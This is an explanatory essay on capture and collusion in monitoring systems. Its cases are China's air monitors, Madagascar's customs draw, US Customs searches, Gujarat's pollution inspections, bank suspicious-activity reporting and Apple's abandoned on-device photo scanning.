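A firm that doesn't control its auditor's fee loses the most obvious way to influence the auditor, but the two can still make a private deal. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's output depends on effort and on conditions that the owner can't see. When conditions are good, the worker can make little effort and blame bad conditions for the result. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were good. The supervisor can't forge this proof but can hide it, so the worker has a reason to pay for silence.

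The owner can make the deal unprofitable in two ways. One is to pay the supervisor at least as much for unwelcome evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. The other is to make the worker's pay depend less on results, so that the worker has less to gain from hiding evidence. The first makes supervision more expensive and the second reduces the worker's effort, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to the owner than an honest one.

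A factory that faces a fine of 400 if its inspector hands over proof of a violation would pay the inspector up to 400 to withhold it. An inspector on a flat salary gains from taking even a small bribe, unless someone might find out. If the ministry pays 400 for proof, the factory can't outbid it, but the reward uses up the entire fine. Lowering the fine to 200 halves the reward the ministry must offer, but also makes breaking the law cheaper.

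These figures assume that a bribe is worth as much to the inspector as it costs the factory. Usually it is worth less, because cash is risky to accept and a favour is less useful than cash. If the inspector values a bribe of 400 at only 240, a reward of 240 is enough. A principal can therefore also discourage collusion by making favours harder to deliver.

All this depends on Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge evidence, since otherwise a reward for proof would also encourage framing.

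### How Chinese cities got close to their monitors

China tried to prevent such deals when it took air monitoring stations away from local governments. Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye (2026) study this reform in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. Starting in 2016, the central government handed about 1,500 stations to six private firms. It divided the country's cities into 12 groups, gave each firm two groups, and paid the operating costs itself. Officials spread each firm's cities over several provinces, hoping to stop the firm from getting too close to any local government.

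The city therefore neither chose nor paid its monitor, but it could still offer the firm other work. Cities also run their own stations, for example in industrial zones, and buy equipment and services for them from the same six firms.

After the reform, cities began to favour the firm that ran their national stations. The chance of a contract between a city and that firm in any quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The rate before the reform was 12.5%. A simpler calculation gives a rise of 10.4 points. The rise came quickly, and mainly in cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger in 2018 and so still had a realistic chance of promotion. In Tirole's terms, these officials had the most to gain from a favourable report.

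Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3% to 5% less pollution, depending on the measure, but satellite readings of the surrounding area did not change. Penalties for air pollution also shifted from firms within 15 km of a station to firms 30 to 45 km away. This was mostly because the distant firms received more penalties, while penalties for nearby firms changed little.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the improvement in cities that were relatively polluted to begin with and signed contracts with their monitors. Satellite data show that between late 2015 and late 2018, fine particle pollution fell by about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less in these cities than in other relatively polluted cities. The researchers divide this shortfall by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, which is Axbard and Deng's estimate of the reduction achieved by the earlier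 programme of automatic monitoring. The percentage therefore compares a loss after one reform with the gain from another, and is weak evidence about China as a whole.

The economist Lin Yang raised several other doubts when the study was presented at a conference (Yang 2026, *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*). The main one is that the cities may have moved pollution instead of hiding it. Suppose a city moves a polluting workshop from 2 km to 7 km away from a station. The air at the station really does get cleaner, but a satellite reading averaged over a 10 km radius stays the same. Tampering with the station would produce the same pattern in the data. Satellite measurements are also imprecise and could miss a real improvement of a few percent.

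The contracts may also have an innocent explanation. A city might hire the firm that already runs its national stations because that firm is easier to deal with and perhaps cheaper. Yang also asks why a firm would risk a valuable national contract for a fairly small local one.

The innocent explanation fits the contracts better than the readings. Convenience could explain why a city hires its own monitor, but not why reported pollution falls just afterwards. Moving polluters away from the station could explain the lower readings, but it would be odd for the fall to begin when a contract is signed and for penalties to shift away from the area around the station. However, a city could move polluters without fining them, so counting the plants near each station would help settle the question. Fisman and colleagues also checked their results against a different satellite measure that depends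 less on modelling. Yang thinks this check helps but should go further.

Collusion of this kind happened in the city of Linfen in 2018, when people blocked the stations' air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and pointed electric fans at the sampling ports, which lowered the readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the private operator, and a court sentenced the former head of the environment bureau to two years in prison. The case shows that an outside operator's staff can take part in tampering, but not that procurement contracts bought such help elsewhere.

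Even if Fisman and colleagues are right, the reform may have been worthwhile. Yang points out that local officials could once tamper with the stations for free, and now have to spend money on contracts to get the same result.

### Testing the remedies

**Rotation** limits the time a monitor and a firm have to build trust and return favours, but it was not enough to prevent false audits in Gujarat. An audit firm there could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the audits were still largely false. The plant also chose the next auditor, so an auditor who wanted work elsewhere still needed a reputation for leniency. Rotation probably does more when someone else chooses the auditor. It also loses knowledge, which is a serious drawback in financial auditing, where a newcomer may need a long time to understand a company's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assignments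 of more than a year in such cases.

**Bans on side business** address the Chinese problem more directly. China could have barred the six firms from selling to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that the government held back because a ban would have discouraged firms from bidding to monitor. The firms best able to run a monitoring station also sell monitoring equipment, and cities are their natural customers. A ban would also have to cover subsidiaries and the years after the monitoring contract ends, because cities could otherwise delay the favour or route it through a subsidiary.

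Publishing the contracts is a cheaper partial remedy, since anyone can then look for suspicious patterns. The Chinese study was possible because a government database had made nearly all contracts since 2015 public. In 2024 the database began showing the public only the last three years of contracts.

**Paying for accuracy** avoids a problem with the bonuses for Punjab's tax collectors, who earned more by collecting more. An auditor in Gujarat gained nothing by exaggerating a plant's pollution, because an overstatement was also an error. But the Gujarat formula averaged errors across pollutants, so overstating one could offset understating another. It also ranked auditors against each other, so if they had all understated pollution by the same amount, half of them would still have collected the top rate. Such an agreement would have been hard to arrange among 27 audit firms, but much easier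 among three or four.

The last remedy is **a second independent measurement**, which an accuracy bonus needs as a benchmark. In Gujarat, the backchecks made both the bonus and the threat of losing work possible, and their effect seems to have spread. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked at plants under the old rules became more accurate at other plants under those rules, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. The China case also suggests the need for a second measurement, since the stations were paid centrally but researchers found the suspicious pattern only when they compared the readings with satellite data.

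Those who check the auditors can be captured too. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the backcheckers might have begun colluding with the auditors. Their design made this less likely by using colleges that audited a different class of plants and so did not compete with the auditors for clients. Satellites are harder to influence, but at the resolution used in China their data can't distinguish a tampered sensor from a relocated factory.

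Another approach is to test the monitor with a case where the principal already knows the answer. The economist David Rahman proposed in 2012 that a principal should sometimes change conditions at random and see whether the monitor reports the change. A pollution board could similarly slip water samples of known concentration in among those an auditor's laboratory analyses. This is much cheaper than sending engineers to a plant, and the laboratory can't tell which samples are the test. But it would catch only a dishonest laboratory, not an auditor who fills the bottles with tap water.

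## Choosing whom to inspect: random draws, risk scores and discretion

A regulator that cannot inspect everyone has to choose whom to inspect. In 2000, for example, US customs officers searched only about one in 9,000 travellers arriving by air. Whoever picks the targets can abuse that power even if the inspectors report their findings honestly. A computer can pick targets at random, a formula can rank them by risk, or an official can use judgment.

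### How a customs office sorts cargo

Customs offices combine random draws, risk scores and discretion. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where customs uses the same clearance software as more than 100 other agencies.

An importer's agent, called a customs broker, files an electronic declaration of the goods' type, weight, value and origin. The tax depends on this declaration, and the most common fraud is to understate the value. GasyNet, a public-private partnership that works for the customs service, gives each declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends a channel. Goods in the blue channel leave without inspection. In the yellow channel an inspector checks only the documents, and in the red channel the inspector is also expected to examine the cargo. For a few especially risky declarations,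 GasyNet also sends the inspector an estimate of the goods' true value.

The software then gives the declaration to the inspector on duty with the shortest queue. Brokers shouldn't be able to predict who that will be, so this works much like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. The inspector can change the channel and decides whether to accept the declared value and whether to report fraud. The port manager can move a declaration to another inspector, for example when someone is ill.

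Madagascar, like many countries, has a trusted trader scheme that gives member importers fast clearance with minimal border checks. This frees inspectors to focus on other importers, but it also makes trusted status very useful to smugglers.

### Detecting a rigged draw

Madagascar gets almost half of its tax revenue from customs, and most of that comes through the port of Toamasina. The port had about 16 inspectors. Each oversaw some $17 million in tax a year and earned a salary of roughly $11,000. A broker with an undervalued shipment had good reason to pay for a friendly inspector.

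Comparing actual pairings with expected ones can expose such a deal. An inspector who handles 10% of all declarations in the port should handle about 10% of each broker's. Suppose that a broker files 200 declarations in six months:

| | Share of all declarations in the port | Expected from this broker | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 10% | 20 | 60 |
| Inspector B | 12% | 24 | 18 |
| Inspector C | 8% | 16 | 12 |
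| Everyone else | 70% | 140 | 110 |

Inspector A handled 60 of this broker's 200 declarations, or 30%, which is 20 percentage points more than A's 10% share of all declarations at the port. If the broker's declarations were assigned at random, A would get more than 30 of them only about once in a hundred times, and would almost never get 60. Fast inspectors get more work, but the comparison accounts for this by using each inspector's own share of the port's total.

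With about 46 regular brokers, Toamasina had more than 700 possible pairings of inspector and broker, so at a one-in-a-hundred threshold a few would look suspicious by chance. Chalendard and colleagues used a somewhat stricter test and still found excess pairing in about 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017.

They then checked whether these declarations were worth cheating on. Half of them had a potential tax bill above $20,000, compared with a quarter of the others. Inspectors were also more lenient with them. For every 10 points of excess pairing, clearance was about 20% faster and the chance that the inspector reported fraud fell by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 8%. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for heavy workloads and for inspectors who simply knew a broker well. They found no excess pairing among goods that owed no tax, where there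 was little reason to rig the draw.

Chalendard and colleagues never observed a bribe, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. An outside auditor found someone using the software's administrator account several times a day, though most customs services need it a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who would not normally deal with the public. One inspector complained of never getting "the good declarations".

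Without the scheme, the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26% more tax, and the port's total revenue would have been about 3% higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for more than half of the loss. Yet inspectors with more excess pairing collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the rigged draw sent them the most valuable cargo. Madagascar paid bonuses for revenue and speed as well as for detecting fraud, so it may well have rewarded some of its most corrupt staff.

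The method misses bribery when every inspector in a port takes bribes on the same terms, because brokers then have no reason to rig the draw and the pairings look random.

### Handing the draw to an outside body

After seeing an early version of the results, the head of customs punished several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 the customs service handed the draw to GasyNet, and excess pairing fell to almost zero.

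The manipulation resumed about four months later. Staff in the IT department had found a way to switch off the automatic message that told GasyNet about each new declaration, so declarations filed while it was off never entered the draw. They withheld 7.2% of declarations (1,275 out of 17,736) this way, including some innocent ones that brokers happened to file during those periods. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that when a withheld declaration went to an inspector who was already paired too often with the broker, customs collected less than half of the tax it would have collected without corruption.

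GasyNet ran the draw honestly throughout, but customs staff still controlled which declarations went into it. A simple way to catch this is to compare the declarations in the draw with those that cleared customs, since any that appear only on the clearance list bypassed the draw. Yet the manipulation was discovered only about a year after the outside draw began, and ending it required better IT systems. An agency that relies on a random draw therefore needs someone to make this comparison every day, preferably someone who doesn't answer to the people running its computers.

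### Bribes that both sides want, and bribes that officials extort

Toamasina's brokers apparently wanted to pay, because they saved more in tax than the bribe cost. Sequeira and Djankov (2014), in *Corruption and firm behavior*, call this collusive corruption, and they call extortion coercive corruption. To measure both, they asked eight firms of clearing agents to record the bribes paid on 1,300 shipments through two competing ports, Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. Officials took a bribe on 53% of the shipments in Maputo and on just over a third in Durban.

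Importers in Mozambique who paid collusive bribes to evade duty often paid only about 0.2% of the duty due, which would be $20 on a bill of $10,000, so the government lost far more than the officials gained.

South African firms using the port of Maputo had no import duties to evade there, since their goods were only passing through. But they had to leave a refundable deposit in case the goods stayed in Mozambique, and officials could threaten to raise it unless the firm paid a bribe. Firms whose goods exposed them to this threat were willing to send cargo an average of 319 km further to use Durban instead. In the most extreme case, the detour cost three times as much as the bribe would have. Firms said they avoided Maputo because they couldn't predict how much an official would demand.

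Officials could also threaten a physical inspection, which could hold up a shipment for as long as four days.

Drawing inspectors at random helps against collusion, because the broker can't count on getting a particular one. It does little for an honest trader if any of the inspectors might demand money. Moving staff around may not help either. Maputo's customs service moved some officials to a new post after as little as six weeks, and Sequeira and Djankov suggest that short postings may make officials more eager to take what they can. In Durban, agents filed their documents online and rarely met customs officials, but port staff found other ways to extract money, such as threatening to move cargo into expensive storage.

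Unlike collusion, extortion has a victim with a reason to complain. An agency can use this by recording who ordered each inspection and why, and by requiring a second person to approve the most burdensome ones. US Customs made similar changes in 1999, although to address alleged racial bias rather than bribery.

### How US Customs searched fewer travellers

In the late 1990s, any US customs inspector could decide to search an arriving passenger's body for drugs. According to background material for a May 1999 US House hearing, inspectors had searched 50,892 of the previous year's 71.5 million international air passengers, mostly by patting down their clothes. Of those searched, 43.3% were Black or Hispanic. Nearly 100 African American women had joined a class action alleging that inspectors singled them out because of their race and sex.

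The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared whom inspectors searched with what they found in about 102,000 searches over two years (*Better Targeting of Airline Passengers for Personal Searches Could Produce Better Results*, 2000). Pat-downs found contraband 3% of the time, strip searches 23% and x-rays 31%. Among US citizens whom inspectors had selected for a search in fiscal year 1998, Black women were nine times as likely as White women to be x-rayed, but their x-rays were less than half as likely to reveal contraband.

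Comparing how often inspections find violations in different groups is a useful test for bias in any inspection system. If inspectors required equally strong evidence before x-raying anyone, they should find contraband at roughly similar rates in each group. A much lower rate for one group suggests that inspectors x-rayed its members on weaker evidence. It isn't proof, because average rates can differ for other reasons, and the data didn't include each flight's origin, which inspectors took into account.

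Kelly (1999), in *Testimony by Commissioner Raymond Kelly*, told Congress that Customs inspectors now needed a supervisor's approval for a search, and that only the most senior manager at the airport could approve an x-ray. At five busy airports, inspectors could call a lawyer at any hour to ask whether they had enough grounds to go further. Inspectors also had to log every search, including the traveller's race. Customs later replaced a list of 43 suspicious signs with six broad categories, such as contradictions in a traveller's story or an alert from a sniffer dog. Some of the old signs were out of date. Kelly's example was buying a ticket a few days before the flight, which had become normal once people could find last-minute discounts online.

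The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Customs Personal Search Policies, Procedures, and Training Appear Reasonable* (2002) gives the results:

| Fiscal year | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Air passengers searched | 23,108 | 9,013 |
| Searches that found any violation | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Searches that led to a drug seizure | 514 (2.2%) | 645 (7.2%) |
| White passengers searched | 7,244 | 2,835 |
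| Hispanic passengers searched | 6,768 | 2,730 |
| Black passengers searched | 4,256 | 2,441 |

Searches fell by 61% in a year, after falling by more than half since 1998. The percentages imply that inspectors found roughly 1,300 violations in both years, so they caught about as many people while searching some 14,000 fewer innocent people. The inspector general did not verify Customs' data, and nobody knows how many smugglers passed through unsearched. Smuggling may also have changed. Still, the searches that Customs stopped doing had probably not been catching many people.

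The reform spared many Black travellers a pointless search, but the figures don't show that it removed the racial disparity. Searches of White passengers fell by 61% and those of Black passengers by only 43%, which raised Black passengers' share of searches with a recorded race from 21% to 27%. The real change could be smaller, because inspectors had not recorded a race for 2,666 of the people they searched in 1999. Customs also didn't record the race of passengers it left alone, so it couldn't show that its selection was fair.

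### What random visits missed in Gujarat

US Customs restricted its inspectors' judgment without replacing it. An experiment in Gujarat went further and sent inspectors to factories chosen at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes this trial, which was run with the same pollution board as the audit experiment.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one extra visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The board could not choose where the extra visits went. With these visits, the assigned plants were inspected more than twice as often as the others.

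Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. As the audit experiment had shown, the board rarely punished plants only slightly over the limit, so an extra visit to an ordinary violator probably changed little.

The trial had both increased the number of visits and taken away the board's choice of which plants to visit. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the board picks its targets. They found that the board concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. In simulations, the visits the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

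This is the best evidence here in favour of discretion, but the threefold figure comes from a model that assumes the board tries to cut pollution as much as it can. A regulator that takes money to leave dirty plants alone would choose very differently. Even Gujarat's board had poor information about which plants were dirty, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

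### What better risk information can do

In a second study in Madagascar, *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) estimate that GasyNet's detailed reports on the value of risky goods made inspectors 21.7 percentage points more likely to report fraud and raised the tax collected by about 5%. However, importers were declaring values 37% below GasyNet's on average, so inspectors were still recovering only a small part of the missing tax. The reports had less effect when the potential tax bill was above $10,000, where inspectors could earn the most by ignoring them.

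The researchers also ran a 14-week randomised trial. For some high-risk declarations, the customs risk unit wrote more detailed comments for the inspector. Where GasyNet had not already sent a valuation, these comments raised the chance of a fraud report by 3.1 percentage points. The unit tagged other declarations to tell inspectors that someone would later review their decisions. Inspectors scanned more of this cargo but didn't report more fraud or collect more tax. They may not have taken the threat seriously, since only 6% of inspectors in an earlier survey believed that customs punished unethical conduct. A good risk score helps inspectors who want to find fraud, but someone also has to follow up when inspectors ignore it.

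### When smugglers change route

Smugglers also respond to targeting. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2008 study by the economist Dean Yang of a customs reform that tightened enforcement against one method of evading duty. Importers switched to another method, shipping through duty-exempt export processing zones. Polluters who emit more on days without measurements adapt to enforcement in much the same way.

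This is a problem for risk scores, which are usually based on past cases. Suppose inspectors find drugs in containers from one port, so that port's score rises and they search it more. If the smugglers switch to a port with a low score, inspectors don't look there and so find nothing, which seems to confirm the low score. Anyone trying to stop the smuggling of AI chips should expect the same problem.

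A port can test its risk scores by also inspecting some low-scoring cargo at random. Suppose it can inspect 500 of its 10,000 containers. It inspects the 400 with the highest scores and 100 drawn at random from the remaining 9,600. If inspectors find smuggled goods in 80 of the 400 and in 3 of the 100, the score is clearly useful, but the port is probably still missing smuggled goods in close to 300 containers. If the random checks find 12 the next year, smugglers have probably worked out how to get a low score. A rise from 3 to 5 could easily be chance, so a port that wants to detect small changes needs a larger random sample.

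These checks would not deter much by themselves. At a rate of about 1%, the penalty would have to be about 95 times the gain, according to the break-even formula from the inspection game. Their main use is to show whether the score still works.

### When to use chance, scores or judgment

Random selection is usually the best way to assign inspectors. It has few drawbacks where inspectors do similar work, as in Toamasina, and it makes private deals harder to arrange. If a case needs a specialist, the agency can choose randomly among qualified inspectors.

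Violations are rarely spread evenly, and most random visits find little. Risk scores work well for cargo, where an agency has many similar cases and good records. They are less useful when the evidence is in front of the inspector. At one US airport, an inspector stopped a man partly because he was walking strangely, and found that his boots were heavy with heroin. This kind of judgment is worth keeping as long as inspectors must give reasons, get approval for anything intrusive and record what they find, so that someone can later check for bias and extortion.

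How much selection should be random also depends on how an inspection affects innocent people. Opening a container at random is a nuisance, but strip-searching a traveller at random would be outrageous. Random selection is therefore best kept for less intrusive checks, such as scans and document reviews. These should include trusted traders, because otherwise nobody would notice when one stopped deserving that trust.

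## Making banks and online platforms report: trafficking, money laundering and abuse images

Some crimes have no fixed site for an inspector to visit. A trafficker may use a different hotel every week, and people who trade child abuse images do so in private messages. Both crimes leave traces in the records of private firms, so many states require or allow those firms to act as monitors. Banks, for example, monitor their customers and report the suspicious ones.

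In the US, about 335,000 banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other businesses file such reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). This costs the state little because the firms pay for the work. But like Gujarat's auditors, a bank earns money from the customers it is supposed to check. The state counters this with the threat of fines. Fines came to over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, most of it from TD Bank.

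### From a bank's alert to a trafficking case

In a hypothetical case, a trafficker forces several women to sell sex in Houston, Dallas and Atlanta and takes their earnings. Associates deposit the cash into a single account, $8,000 or $9,000 at a time, and someone withdraws it near the Mexican border. Investigators call this a *funnel account*. The associates keep the deposits small because US banks must automatically report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day.

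The bank's software raises an alert because the account holder is supposedly a hairdresser in Houston but receives cash in three cities. An analyst at the bank looks for an innocent explanation. Analysts close many alerts at this stage, but this one also finds payments for hotel rooms and online adverts. The bank files a *suspicious activity report*, normally within 30 days. The report names the people and accounts and explains the suspicion in writing. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about it.

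The report goes to the country's *financial intelligence unit*, which is FinCEN in the US and part of the National Crime Agency in the UK. It may then sit in a database until someone searches for it. In the US, 464 agencies can search the database. Suppose that months later a hotel clerk in Atlanta tells a detective about the women, and the detective searches for the name on the booking. The search finds the report, which leads the detective to the account and then to the other two cities. If there is credible evidence of money laundering, the detective can also go through FinCEN to ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions whether they hold accounts for the suspect. Agencies made 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025.

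The bank's records show who received the money, but not whether anyone was forced. Force or deception distinguishes trafficking from *smuggling*, in which people pay someone to take them across a border. Prosecutors will usually need the women's testimony as well.

Real warning signs are often vaguer than in this case. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 about suspected smuggling, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that in 59% of the reports from money transfer firms and similar businesses, one reason for filing was that the business couldn't verify how the sender and recipient knew each other. The same is true of many ordinary payments, such as $200 sent to a friend.

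### How many reports get used

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. UK firms filed 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), and banks filed more than 80% of them.

FinCEN doesn't say how many reports investigators ever read, but some of its figures indicate how they use them. Criminal investigators at the US tax service searched the database in 94% of their cases. Of the investigations they opened in 2025, 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% began with a report. So the investigators used the reports far more often to support existing cases than to start new ones.

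About 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total, named people under investigation in five major FBI programmes. The share of useful reports must be higher, since many other agencies search the database and a report may help years later. Courts convicted 2,795 people in FBI cases "tied to" filings, though that phrase could cover anything from a report that provided a decisive lead to one that merely existed. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of users who search the data called it valuable, but FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

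UK banks can also use reports to ask the authorities for consent before making a suspicious payment, and this use is easier to measure. The authorities took 2.8 days on average to decide. These requests kept £382.6 million from suspected criminals in 2024–25.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has a million accounts and 1 in 10,000 belongs to a money launderer. Its software flags 99% of the launderers' accounts, but also 1% of everyone else's.

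| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are true, or about 1 in 100. The software wrongly flags only a small share of innocent accounts, but there are so many of them that false alerts far outnumber true ones.

Catching every guilty account would add only one true alert. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent accounts, there would be about 100 false alerts, and about half of all alerts would be true. Searching where guilt is more common also helps. If a tip narrows the search to 10,000 accounts that include all 100 launderers, the original software gives 99 true alerts and 99 false ones.

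The bank's analysts are supposed to filter out the false alerts before anything reaches the state. Reviewing 10,098 alerts at half an hour each would keep about three people busy for a year. How they handle the doubtful cases depends on which consequences the bank fears.

### Crying wolf

A bank may face an enormous fine for failing to report a money launderer, but it usually suffers no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Government agencies can't investigate everything, so they rely on banks to tell them which transactions deserve attention. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the effect of the fines in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). If the fines are excessive, banks also report transactions they barely suspect, and the reports no longer help agencies decide what to investigate.

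In a simplified version of this argument, filing a report costs the bank c and missing a launderer costs it a fine F. A bank that gives a customer a probability π of being guilty will report if πF is greater than c, so its cut-off is c/F. Let c be $100, and suppose the bank can sort its million accounts into three groups:

- 200 look very suspicious, and 60 of them are guilty (30%).
- 5,000 look slightly odd, and 30 of them are guilty (0.6%).
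- 994,800 look normal, and 10 of them are guilty (0.001%).

The agency can investigate 200 accounts and can't tell the reports apart, so it picks at random.

| Fine | Bank's cut-off | Reports | Guilty accounts reported | Guilty accounts the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 5,200 | 90 | 3 or 4 |
| $20 million | 0.0005% | 1,000,000 | 100 | almost certainly none |

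Higher fines put more guilty accounts in front of the agency, yet it catches fewer of them.

Lowering the fine would weaken the bank's incentive to look for launderers. Another option is to charge the bank for each report. With a fine of $100,000 and a fee of $900 per report, the cut-off goes back up to 1% and the bank reports only the first group. Gujarat's accuracy bonus worked similarly, because auditors lost money by erring in either direction. Designers of identity checks for sellers of AI computing power will also have to decide which errors to punish.

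Real reports differ from one another, and agencies can search them by name, so a detective who already has a suspect can find the one useful report among millions of useless ones. Excessive reporting should therefore mainly hinder the search for *new* suspects, which would fit the tax investigators' figures.

US banks file many empty reports on cannabis businesses. Cannabis is legal in many states but not under federal law, so banks report these businesses even when nothing seems wrong. Roughly 80% of these reports flag no suspicious activity, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

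Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. So pressure on banks doesn't have to ruin the reports. The reason may be that inspectors can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas fines only punish the bank for what it missed.

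US regulators have also decided that banks report too much. In October 2025 they issued guidance meant to reduce unnecessary filings, described in JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. The fiscal year with 4.8 million reports had just ended, so those counts can't show whether the guidance worked.

### What reporting costs innocent customers

The ban on telling customers about a report protects investigations, but it also prevents an innocent customer from explaining the reported activity, and the bank may close the account. If a customer earns the bank $200 a year and sets off two alerts a year that cost $150 each to review, the bank loses $100 a year on that customer, guilty or not. Closing the account also removes the risk of a fine. About 13% of the cannabis reports record that the bank ended its relationship with the customer, but cannabis is an unusual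 industry and the figure can't be applied to others.

Most of the reports in FinCEN's figures don't involve any suspicion. In fiscal year 2025 firms filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, more than four for every suspicious activity report. Someone who sells a car for $12,000 in cash and takes the money to the bank ends up in the database. Only about 1% of the tax service's new investigations began with one of these cash reports, but in two-thirds of them the main subject appeared in one. The government keeps records on a very large number of innocent people because a few of those records will be useful later.

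Officials and their computer systems searched the data 63.9 million times that year. Judge and Kashyap (2024) warn that the US system can restrict access to banking and infringe on civil liberties, often in ways that are not apparent. They add that there has been very little public debate about it. The usual legal protections against misuse of such records are warrants and limits on what the records can be used for.

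### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

Online platforms can search for pictures already identified as child abuse, which is a much more specific target than suspicious behaviour. In *hash matching*, software turns each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Hashes used for photos are designed to stay the same when someone resizes a picture or edits it slightly.

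Companies usually do this on their own servers, so they need to be able to see the pictures. That is impossible with *end-to-end encryption*, where only the devices of the sender and the recipient can read the content. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would do the matching on the phone instead, for photos on their way to its iCloud storage. It had five steps:

1. **Matching.** The phone would compute each photo's hash and compare it with a scrambled list. The owner could not read the list or find out whether a photo had matched.
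2. **Sealing.** The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to each photo, containing the result and a small copy of the picture.
3. **Threshold.** Each matching voucher would hold one piece of a key, and Apple expected to require 30 matches before it could open any of them, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports. The mathematics resembles drawing a line through points. Two points fix a straight line, but one point leaves every direction open. Apple's version needed 30 points.
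4. **Second check.** Apple's servers would test the small copies with a different hash. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, explains that this was meant to catch harmless pictures that someone had doctored to cause false matches.
5. **Human review.** An Apple employee would look at the copies before the company reported anyone.

Apple claimed that the chance of a false positive was one in a trillion, according to *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021). The threshold of 30 matches makes this claim more plausible. If one innocent photo in a million matched by accident, a person with 20,000 photos would have about a 2% chance of one false match, but practically no chance of 30. This assumes that false matches are independent, which may not be true for someone with dozens of nearly identical photos.

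The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and some security researchers feared that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. A low error rate wouldn't prevent this, because the phone would search for whatever was on the list, which its owner couldn't read. A government could secretly add a protest leaflet, and phones would detect it as accurately as they detect abuse images.

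Apple replied that it would include a hash only if child protection organisations under at least two governments had supplied it. Every phone in the world would get the same list, and Apple would publish a code that let users confirm this. Apple also said that its reviewers would recognise a leaflet and not report it, and that it would refuse any government demand to search for other material.

These safeguards would have made it hard for one government to change the list in secret. But the published code would have shown only that everyone had the same list, not what was on it. Cryptographic proofs could have shown more about where the entries came from, but the bigger problem was that all the safeguards were company policy, which a law could override. Once the software was on phones, the company would also have found it harder to refuse a government's demand, because it could no longer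 say that the search was impossible.

Apple postponed the launch within weeks and later scrapped the plan, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. In August 2023 the company explained its decision with arguments similar to its critics', including the risk that searching for one kind of content would open the way to searching for others.

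### The EU dispute over private messages

EU law generally forbids messaging companies from searching private messages. Since 2021 a temporary exception has let them search for child abuse material voluntarily. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that also covered encrypted messages, which companies would have had to scan on users' devices, much as Apple had planned. The European Parliament rejected that part, and the member states eventually did too, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The remaining dispute is whether companies may search everyone's unencrypted messages or only those of suspects.

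Supporters of general scanning argue that victims often can't report the crime. A small child in an abuse video can't call the police, and a teenager afraid of a blackmailer may not dare to. Police can't target a suspect they have never heard of, and scanning often gives them the name. Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), a statement by 247 organisations, calls detection at scale "indispensable". In 2025 Europol processed 1.1 million reports from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects them from the platforms.

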